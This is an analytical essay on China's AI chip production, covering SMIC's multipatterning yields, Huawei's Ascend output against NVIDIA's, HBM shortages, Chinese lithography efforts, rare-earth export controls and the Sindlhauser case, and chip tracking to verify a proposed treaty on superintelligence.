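Huawei designs most of China's own AI chips, and SMIC makes a growing share of their processors. The memory maker CXMT has begun to supply HBM. All three companies still depend on foreign machines, and Huawei also uses foreign memory. The shortage of HBM limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish in 2026, and SMIC's lack of EUV machines limits how good those chips can be.

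### How SMIC prints 7 nm chips without EUV

The finest wires on a 7 nm chip lie about 40 nm apart, measured from the middle of one to the middle of the next. In a single exposure, an immersion DUV machine can only print lines about 80 nm apart, so SMIC has to use multipatterning. There are two common ways to do this:

- **Splitting the pattern between masks.** The machine exposes every other line, other machines etch those lines, and the wafer goes back for the lines in between. If the later exposure is a few nanometres off, neighbouring lines may touch.
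- **Doubling the lines with a film.** The chipmaker prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls of film, and repeating the process gives four. This avoids most of the alignment problem, but it only makes regular parallel lines, which further exposures have to cut wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Low and colleagues note that TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion DUV in 2018, which shows that the method works. They credit much of SMIC's progress to Liang Mong Song, one of its chief executives, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and to the engineers he brought with him. Another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, may soon make 7 nm chips too, according to TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026).

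Every extra pass can ruin some dies. As an illustration, suppose a chip needs 60 more passes than it would with EUV, each with its own exposure, etching and cleaning, and each pass ruins 0.5% of the dies:

share of dies that survive the extra passes = (1 − 0.005)^60 = 0.74

Neither the 60 nor the 0.5% comes from SMIC. The table shows how much the result depends on the loss per pass. Its last column assumes the yield would otherwise be 80%.

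| Loss per extra pass | Dies left after 60 passes | Final yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 89% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 59% |
| 1.0% | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15% | 50% | 40% |

Industry insiders put SMIC's yield on Huawei's AI processors at about 40%, half the usual figure. If the extra passes alone caused this shortfall, each would have to ruin about 1.15% of the dies. The true loss per pass is probably smaller, because SMIC also has less practice than TSMC and can't buy the best American etching and inspection machines.

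Large dies make the problem worse. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same defect density, only 18% of 665 mm² dies and 35% of 400 mm² dies would work. Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm², and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². On these assumptions, SMIC would get more than three times as many working dies from a wafer with the smaller design, though each die does less computing.

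SMIC's best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that NVIDIA uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than its current one. SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm chips, but apparently without a usable yield so far.

### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, but Huawei later obtained AI dies from it through an intermediary, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), puts the number at more than 2.9 million dies. Epoch AI puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million. The two figures are compatible. Assuming a price of about $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and each would have to yield about 58 working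 dies to reach 2.9 million. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer.

Each 910C uses two dies, so this supply was enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs. Huawei used it to keep production going in 2024 and 2025 while SMIC learned to make the same dies.

SMIC now has enough wafer capacity that it could make many more AI processors by making fewer phone chips. Patel and colleagues estimated its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the 35% yield above, a million Ascend 950s would need about 41,000 wafers, which is less than 6% of a year's production at 60,000 a month.

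Memory is much scarcer. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, mostly in the weeks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Some HBM arrived later, attached to cheap chips that didn't work, so the buyer could remove the memory and reuse it. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this route had closed.

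CXMT has to replace these imports. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT has hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, but its HBM is still about two generations behind theirs.

### Less than 4% of NVIDIA's output

In its 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support, then converted the chips into H100-equivalents. The table gives its median estimates for 2026. The last column was calculated from Epoch AI's total by counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and attributing the rest of the total to the 910C.

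| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The same method puts NVIDIA's 2026 production at about 5.9 million chips, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so the total computing power of its chips would be 3.8% of NVIDIA's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share is at most 6%.

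Half of Huawei's chips this year are 950PRs, which probably use a cheaper and slower kind of memory. A 950PR takes 80 milliseconds to read all 128 gigabytes of its memory, while the largest version of the 950DT reads its 144 gigabytes in 36 milliseconds. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but less reading from memory than writing the answer does, so slow memory matters less.

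Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, alone. It assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, because other Chinese designers want more of it, and that a finished chip appears five months after its memory wafers enter production. It broke the result into two factors:

gap in computing output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

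If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, its output of computing power would be around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. In 2026 NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have narrowed the HBM gap to 11 times. But NVIDIA's newer chips will then get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so its output will still be about 100 times Huawei's.

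This 1% excludes the 950PR, although Huawei can probably get all of that chip's memory in China. Including the 950PR would raise the 2026 figure to about 2%. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates are also highly speculative, because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of NVIDIA's.

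Measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of NVIDIA's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Software reduces the performance Huawei's customers get from its chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA's chips.

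Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an NVIDIA rack. The system's theoretical computing power equals that of about 4,100 H100s, but distant chips have to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows the system.

Huawei also plans to stack one die on another, starting with phone chips and moving to AI processors from 2030. Stacking would put more transistors in the same area without finer lithography, and China can still import many of the bonding machines needed. Yield is again the difficulty, because both dies have to work. On the assumptions above, about half of all pairs of phone dies would work, but only 1% to 2% of pairs of 800 mm² dies.

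### What SemiAnalysis expected in 2025

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it got more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips.

Their estimate for Chinese HBM has held up well so far. Epoch AI puts the number of chips with Chinese HBM at 240,000, although it assumes a different chip with fewer and larger stacks. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers.

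But total production seems to have nearly doubled, from about 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, mainly because of the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but thought it unsuitable for leading models. They didn't foresee that Huawei would design a chip for the one stage where slower memory does less harm. The stockpile also lasted longer than they expected. Huawei's computing output grew less than its chip count, because a 950PR has only about 60% of the computing power of a 910C.

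Epoch AI's own forecast could go wrong in the same way. It assumes that Huawei will follow its published plans, which include no other chips with slow memory through 2029.

### The Chinese DUV machines of 2026

China began mass production of immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The machines are made by Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in Shanghai in 2023. It has taken in teams from SMEE, the country's oldest lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, which belongs to a group of companies with ties to Huawei. Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

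Twenty machines would be about a third of what Chinese fabs have recently imported each year. ASML planned to make around 130 immersion machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, so Aishengna's output would be about 12% of what ASML planned for 2027. The Chinese machines still need testing and don't yet match ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts warned that making a few machines is very different from making ones that print thousands of wafers accurately and without breakdowns.

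Most of the machines' parts come from China, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers are holding back production. The machine that Yuliangsheng helped to develop has Zeiss lenses, according to a Financial Times report described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from old ASML machines or through middlemen. A manufacturer can build a few machines with salvaged lenses, but probably not a hundred a year.

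Huawei pays for much of the work on Chinese chipmaking machines and persuades fabs to test them, which the fabs had little reason to do until recently. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm lithography machine in 2011 but has sold hardly any. A Chinese executive said in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a Chinese lithography machine in its fab (quoted in Low et al.).

### An EUV prototype that makes light but no chips

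Chinese engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made any working chips by December 2025. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

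Former ASML engineers built the machine, working under false names inside a closed site. China had been recruiting chip experts abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The engineers take parts from old ASML machines and buy others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together, earning a bonus for each success. Cameras film their desks as they work.

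The optics are the weakest part, unsurprisingly, since the light in an EUV machine is reflected eleven times and some is lost each time. The team hasn't been able to get mirrors like Zeiss's, and the substitutes that a research institute in Changchun is developing still need a lot of work.

Another Chinese group, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source in October 2026. The company says that 90% of the light source's parts are Chinese and that it will be ready for commercial use in three to five years. It produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML needed 250 watts for volume production.

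Some of these announcements may have political aims. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), South Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho suggests that China wants to convince the United States that export controls are useless and should end. Another South Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, points out that state-funded researchers have to show results to keep their funding. The Shenzhen prototype is harder to explain this way because China kept it secret.

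### Why the forecasts differ

Low and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project and The Substrate in June 2026, based their forecast on ASML's history. They took the time that ASML and its customers needed between two milestones and added it to the date when China reached the earlier one:

Chinese date = date of China's starting point + years ASML and its customers needed from the same point

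| Machine and starting point | Years needed | Forecast for China |
|---|---|---|
| DUV, from the start of the industry's or China's development | 27 to 30 | 2032 to 2038 |
| DUV, from Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype | 8 to 11 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV, from the start of a national effort in 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038 to 2044 |
| EUV, from the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 | 12 to 14 | 2037 to 2039 |

The DUV forecasts are for machines that can make 7 nm chips in large-scale commercial production, and the EUV forecasts are for 5 nm chips. Low and colleagues conclude that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV.

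The EUV forecast depends heavily on which ASML machine the Shenzhen prototype resembles. Low and colleagues compare it with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, 19 years before 5 nm production began, and a comparison with that machine would give a forecast of 2044. A comparison with ASML's more complete prototype of 2010 would give 2035. Low and colleagues also assume that China moves at ASML's pace. SMEE has been much slower than that since 2002, but Yuliangsheng had a prototype about three years after its founding.

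Other forecasters expect Chinese DUV machines sooner. According to TrendForce, the bank UBS expects China to make them in volume between 2028 and 2031, but thinks EUV machines are unlikely for about a decade. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030.

These forecasts describe different milestones, so they conflict less than they seem to. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so Patel's prediction for 2030 could hold even if commercial production doesn't start until the late 2030s. The Shenzhen prototype may already come close to fulfilling his prediction. UBS may also be counting DUV machines for simpler chips, such as 28 nm ones, which need less accurate alignment. TrendForce's headline about a "Chinese ASML" by 2030 is misleading, since the professor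 it cites said that one could emerge within a decade.

People still disagree about how much faster China can go than ASML did. It can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to use xenon instead of tin, hire ASML's people, steal its secrets and study its machines. The state doesn't need a profit, and the third phase of its chip investment fund has $48 billion to spend. Low and colleagues also expect AI to speed up the design and software work, though engineers will still have to test materials and machines physically.

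But SMIC has less expertise than the customers who tested ASML's machines, and China's suppliers have less experience than Zeiss. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the Chinese market for the photoresists used in the better DUV machines, and they have barely started on photoresists for EUV.

UBS's range seems reasonable for Chinese DUV machines that make simpler chips in quantity. For 7 nm chips, the early to mid-2030s seem more likely, and commercial EUV would be surprising before 2035. A government that accepts slow and expensive production could get some useful chips from EUV a few years earlier than a commercial company would. It would still need many machines to catch up, since ASML has already delivered hundreds.

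### Do controls speed up substitution?

Executives at NVIDIA and ASML argue that export controls push China to replace foreign technology sooner. Both companies want to keep selling to China, so they have a reason to say this, but the argument is still worth testing.

China was trying to replace foreign lithography long before October 2022. It founded SMEE in 2002 to build DUV machines, started a second national programme in 2008 after the first failed, and in 2015 set a goal of making EUV machines. These efforts achieved little, partly because Chinese fabs could buy better machines from ASML. Low and colleagues note that buying from ASML is still a fab's best choice whenever it is allowed. Controls remove that choice, which is the best reason to think they speed up substitution.

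Much of the recent effort followed American restrictions, some of them earlier than those of 2022. The recruiting drive began in 2019, the year the Dutch government blocked the EUV sale and the United States restricted Huawei. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020, and Huawei began building up Chinese toolmakers the following year. Its spending on chipmaking machines rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, the fourth-highest in the world. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's machine in 2025, when it could no longer rely on ASML.

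However, the AI boom began at almost the same time as the 2022 controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, and companies everywhere started buying more AI chips and memory. CXMT might have expanded its HBM production even if Samsung could still sell HBM to China, because there is a worldwide shortage. The timing alone doesn't show how much of China's spending was caused by the controls and how much by the boom.

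The controls also took away some of what Chinese toolmakers learn from, so more effort doesn't necessarily bring faster results. Three people with knowledge of the Chinese programme told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed the country's progress for years. China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, which suggests that its leaders thought the immediate harm outweighed any benefit to CXMT.

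The controls have probably reduced the number of AI chips China has, even if they have increased the share it makes itself. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could have supplied dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but only about 300,000 could be made with Chinese HBM alone. They support the controls, and their calculation leaves out chips that use other memory, but Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million is still far below 5 million. Without the controls, Chinese companies could also have bought NVIDIA's best chips.

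Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. It might have kept buying from ASML and TSMC and let its own toolmakers fail, as it did for much of the 2010s. The United States could have cut it off later, perhaps at a more important moment. Or China might have pursued the same programme anyway, with better machines to learn from and many more chips in the meantime. If the controls bring Chinese EUV forward from 2045 to 2038, for example, they deny China advanced chips for many years before 2038, but leave seven fewer years in which anyone can use ASML to put pressure on it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how important the next ten years of AI are compared with the ten after that.

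A ban on DUV sales and servicing, such as the one Congress is considering in the MATCH Act, would offer a partial test. If SMIC kept Aishengna's machines in testing while ASML could still deliver, then started using them for its most demanding chip layers soon after a ban, that would be good evidence that controls speed up the use of Chinese machines. Determining whether the ban had also improved the machines would require comparing their yields with those Aishengna was already on course to achieve.

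## China's use of rare earths against the same supply chain

China can't yet make EUV machines that print working chips, but it refines most of the rare earths that go into ASML's machines. In October 2025 it claimed authority over foreign products that contain even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. In July 2026 it cut off Sindlhauser Materials, a small German company that supplies ASML.

### Where the metals go

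The rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. An alloy of neodymium, iron and boron makes the strongest permanent magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium helps them keep their strength when hot. Lithography machines use such magnets in the motors that move the mask and the wafer, which must accelerate quickly and stop within nanometres of their target positions. Laser makers add erbium, thulium or ytterbium to crystals and optical fibres. Toolmakers line etching chambers with yttrium oxide because plasma erodes most other materials. Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls* reports that ASML uses several rare earths in its DUV and EUV machines and in its measuring and inspection equipment.

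China also controls exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which aren't rare earths. The transistors in advanced processors contain germanium, and many of the lasers that link servers in data centres contain gallium.

### Why China refines most of them

China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, Chinese refineries processed about three quarters of what other countries mined.

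Refining is the hard part because the metals occur mixed together in the ore. Refiners separate them with acids and solvents in hundreds of repeated steps, which leave toxic and often radioactive waste. News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit* attributes China's lead to decades of investment, lax pollution rules and close links between mines, refineries and factories. Western companies closed their plants in the meantime, and replacing them would take years and billions of dollars.

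Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so a country that refines little of the ore can't easily produce much gallium. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*.

Knowledge of how to refine rare earths is more widespread than knowledge of how to build an EUV machine, so other countries could probably replace Chinese refineries sooner than China could replace ASML. China has tried to slow those countries down. Its October 2025 rules would have required licences to export separation and refining equipment and the chemicals used in it (O Povo, *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos*, 2025). The United States had done much the same when it cut Chinese toolmakers off from American components.

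### The 0.1% rule

In April 2025, during its tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. Within weeks, carmakers had to pause production at some plants (Jackson 2025, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*). European companies were still short of supplies in September, when t-online's *Europa in Unruhe* reported that three quarters of their latest requests had gone unmet.

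On 9 October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls, including holmium, erbium and ytterbium, and extended the controls beyond its borders. From 1 December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the product's value. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, the rule also covered goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining or processing rare earths. The commerce ministry said it would decide case by case on licences for chips at 14 nm and below and for the machines that make them.

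The American rules that reach Dutch machines work in a similar way, but their usual threshold of 25% is 250 times as high.

The 0.1% threshold for a complete EUV machine priced at 240 million euros is 240,000 euros, and the Chinese rare earths in its magnets and coatings might be worth less than that. But the threshold for a 10,000-euro motor is 10 euros, which a motor full of rare-earth magnets would almost certainly exceed. The rule would therefore have affected ASML mainly through its suppliers, who would have needed Chinese permission to send such parts across a border to Veldhoven.

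Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told Bloomberg that the company and its suppliers had the materials they needed for "the next couple of months", because they plan far ahead. They also had over a month to buy more before the rule took effect. But customers wait over a year for ASML's advanced machines, so a couple of months' stock covers only a small part of the orders already placed. Pure metals would be cheap to store for longer, but finished motors and optical parts are harder to stockpile because they cost more and their designs change.

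Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and on 7 November China suspended the October rules for a year, so ASML never had to find out how long its stocks would last. In return for the suspension, the United States paused its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

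### What expires in January 2027

In November 2026 China extended its two main suspensions by two months each. The table shows the position in early December.

| Chinese measure | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
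| Five more rare earths, refining equipment and the 0.1% rule | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to Sindlhauser and 13 other European organisations | July 2026 | In force, with some removals under review |

Although China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium and the other metals, exporters still need ordinary licences, and China still forbids sales to the American military. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund on both restrictions.

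The two governments also disagree about what China promised in 2025. According to the Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*, the White House said then that China would issue general licences for rare earths, in effect removing the April controls for American customers and their suppliers. A year later, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, was still urging China to meet its rare earth commitments.

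Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 but did not make the truce permanent. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. In early December it was therefore still unclear whether the 0.1% rule would take effect in January.

### Sindlhauser Materials

Sindlhauser, in the Bavarian town of Kempten, has sold materials for industrial coatings since 1995. Its customers deposit these metals, alloys, ceramics and rare earths in very thin layers on optics, sensors and semiconductor parts. Xataka's *Un proveedor crítico de ASML puede quedarse sin materias primas chinas* notes that neither company has said publicly which materials Sindlhauser supplies to ASML.

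On 23 July 2026 the EU adopted new sanctions against Russia that also covered 14 companies in mainland China and Hong Kong. The next day China put 14 European organisations on its export control list, including Sindlhauser and the arms maker Rheinmetall. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement, *商务部公告2026年第30号 公布将14家欧盟实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026), bans Chinese exporters from sending them dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It also forbids anyone abroad to supply them with such goods from China, so Sindlhauser couldn't simply buy through a dealer in another country. Exporters can apply for exceptions in special cases. Although the 0.1% rule was suspended at the time, China could still claim authority over trade between two foreign companies.

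Accounts of China's motive for the listing differ. *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* (Tom's Hardware) says the official reason was dealings with Taiwan, but the announcement mentions only national security and non-proliferation. Chinese state radio called the listing a response to the EU's sanctions, according to *China fügt 14 EU-Unternehmen zu Exportkontrollliste hinzu* (陈, 2026).

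Bloomberg reported on 14 October that Sindlhauser got nearly all its rare earths from China and had done little to find other sources. The German and Bavarian governments helped it look for new suppliers, ways to recycle material and funding. In October, people familiar with the case still expected the company to close within months if the ban continued, which suggests they had not found enough.

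European officials were more worried about how Beijing had found such an obscure company. To get a Chinese licence for rare earths, foreign companies have to name their customers, explain where and how they will use the material, and send photographs of the final product. Officials believe China used this information, collected over a year and a half, to work out who supplies ASML. German companies had been sending trade secrets to China without their government's knowledge, and Berlin had no comparable information about its own industry.

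This is plausible, but it is an inference. At least five of the other listed organisations also work with lasers, optics or semiconductor materials, and several of the 14 have military customers. China may have chosen Sindlhauser for that reason and learned of its importance to ASML later.

China's rare earth licensing system lets officials refuse shipments and demand information before approving them. They can then use that information to decide whom to cut off next. The Independent's *European Union welcomes suspension of China's rare earth controls* reported in November 2025 that Europe had wanted a licensing system that would make supplies steadier.

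### One company for another

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, met Chinese officials in Beijing on 8 and 9 October and discussed an exchange in which the EU would lift its restrictions on one Chinese company and China would then lift its restrictions on Sindlhauser. The EU needed the consent of all its member states to do its part.

Some European officials disliked the bargain because they feared that other sanctioned companies would demand the same treatment, and that companies such as Sindlhauser would stop looking for suppliers outside China once the pressure eased.

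On 26 November the EU removed Yusha Group, a textile company from Hubei province, from its sanctions list. It had listed the company in February 2025 over alleged help for Russia. Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision and said it was reviewing applications from European companies, without naming any. UDN linked the decision to Sindlhauser, citing an earlier South China Morning Post report. By early December China had apparently not yet removed Sindlhauser from its own list, so the EU had carried out its side of the exchange and was still waiting for China to do the same.

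According to Dünya's *Çin'in hamleleri Avrupa'yı sıkıştırdı*, there is no confirmed report that the ban stopped ASML's production or delayed a delivery. Stocks may have covered the first four months, or ASML may have another source. If Sindlhauser closed, the delay would depend on how quickly a replacement could meet ASML's requirements. Defence24's *Chinese sanctions and their impact on European supply chains* explains that switching to a new source of a specialised material may require costly tests, new approval and changes to the production process, which can take several months.

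### Why Nexperia's customers felt it sooner

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of it, fearing that its owner would move technology and production to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Within a month, Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico. On 1 November the White House said that China would let the plants resume shipments.

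These chips are far easier to make than EUV mirrors, but the cut affected carmakers quickly because they use the chips every day, keep small stocks and can't finish a car without them. A cut in coating materials would take much longer to affect the supply of AI chips, because the materials have to be made into parts, and the parts built into a lithography machine, before any chips can be made.

The 2022 neon shortage also did less harm than many people expected. Two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's neon for chipmaking stopped work after Russia invaded, and the price of the gas, which DUV lasers need, rose steeply. But chipmakers had stocks, recycled more neon and found other suppliers, and no major fab is known to have closed for lack of it. China's restrictions could be harder to get around, because a government that wants to deny a material can also try to block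 replacements.

### Does mutual dependence restrain either side?

ASML's monopoly depends on its suppliers' sources of material as well as on the suppliers themselves. If the United States and its allies deny China ASML's machines, China can withhold some of the materials that go into them. China's restrictions are less precise than controls on the machines, because rare-earth magnets also go into cars, aircraft and weapons. A broad cut in supply would cause a political crisis in many countries, probably well before it reduced AI chip production.

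That threat has already influenced American policy. Washington eased some restrictions on AI chips after China's controls threatened supplies to several industries, according to The Business Times' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs, Beijing's export controls*. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, called this "a direct acknowledgement of China's growing leverage". President Trump had other reasons to allow chip sales, including NVIDIA's lobbying, so rare earths weren't the only cause.

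China has held back too. When the United States restricted the rental of AI chips abroad in November 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry said this violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but nine days after the announcement it extended the suspension of its minerals ban. Chinese exporters have reason to welcome this. They sent the ministry 135 public questions about export controls in 2025, compared with 43 in the previous six years, and about one in six was a complaint about problems such as delays or extra paperwork.

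Both governments are also trying to become less dependent. The United States has signed agreements with Australia and several Asian countries to secure other supplies of rare earths, though Semafor expects these to take years to arrive (*Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve*, 2025). China is funding its own lithography machines and looking for new ways to apply pressure as other countries diversify. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* describes proposals from October 2026 to control exports of tunnel-boring machines, dredging parts, solar manufacturing equipment, biotechnology and drones.

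Japan's experience suggests that such dependence declines slowly. After China held back rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan helped finance the Australian producer Lynas and reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade or so. In 2026 Japan again faced Chinese restrictions on rare earths.

For the next few years, the case for restraint looks stronger, because neither side can replace what the other supplies. But restraint may weaken as each side gets closer to having replacements. If other countries can build rare earth refineries before China can build commercial EUV machines, China will lose its leverage first, and Beijing may prefer to use it while it still works. A strict ban on DUV sales and servicing under the MATCH Act would give it an occasion to do so.

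## Using chip production to verify an agreed slowdown

Governments have so far used the chip supply chain mainly to deny chips to rival countries. An agreement to slow AI development would depend on monitoring instead, because neither the United States nor China would hold back for long without knowing whether the other was doing the same.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, has produced one of the most detailed plans for such an agreement. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task, until people know how to build it safely. Its plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto its decisions.

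### A limit of 16 chips

The draft has four main rules on computing:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10^23.
- Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or linked by fast connections, must keep them in a declared and monitored data centre.
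- Inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to such a data centre. Factories that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips.

Existing models could keep running on monitored chips. But developers would have to train new models with far less computation than they already use. DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model in 2024.

The 16-chip limit is meant to make forbidden training too slow on unmonitored chips. The time a run takes is:

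time = operations / (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

At 40% of their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second each, 16 H100s need:

10^24 / (16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) = 1.58 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed. Someone trying to break the treaty would presumably choose the faster method, so two years is the safer figure. The table applies both assumptions to larger clusters and shows how hard Scher and colleagues expect it would be to find a cluster of each size.

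| H100s | Time to 10^24 operations (16-bit, 40%) | Time to 10^24 operations (8-bit, 50%) | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 10 months | 4 months | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Difficult |

A higher training limit would make inspectors' work much easier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which ban only runs above 10^27 operations. Even 100,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach that limit, so inspectors could concentrate on the largest sites. But developers could then use a thousand times as much computing per model as the MIRI draft allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take.

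### Following a chip from the factory

The draft calls for monitoring the production of HBM and processor dies, then testing, packaging and server assembly. It leaves the methods to an annex not yet written. The table outlines one possible method, using items that companies mostly have to count anyway.

| Stage | Who records what | False report that a check could expose |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron record each working stack and its buyer | A packaging plant reports fewer AI chips than its memory purchases suggest |
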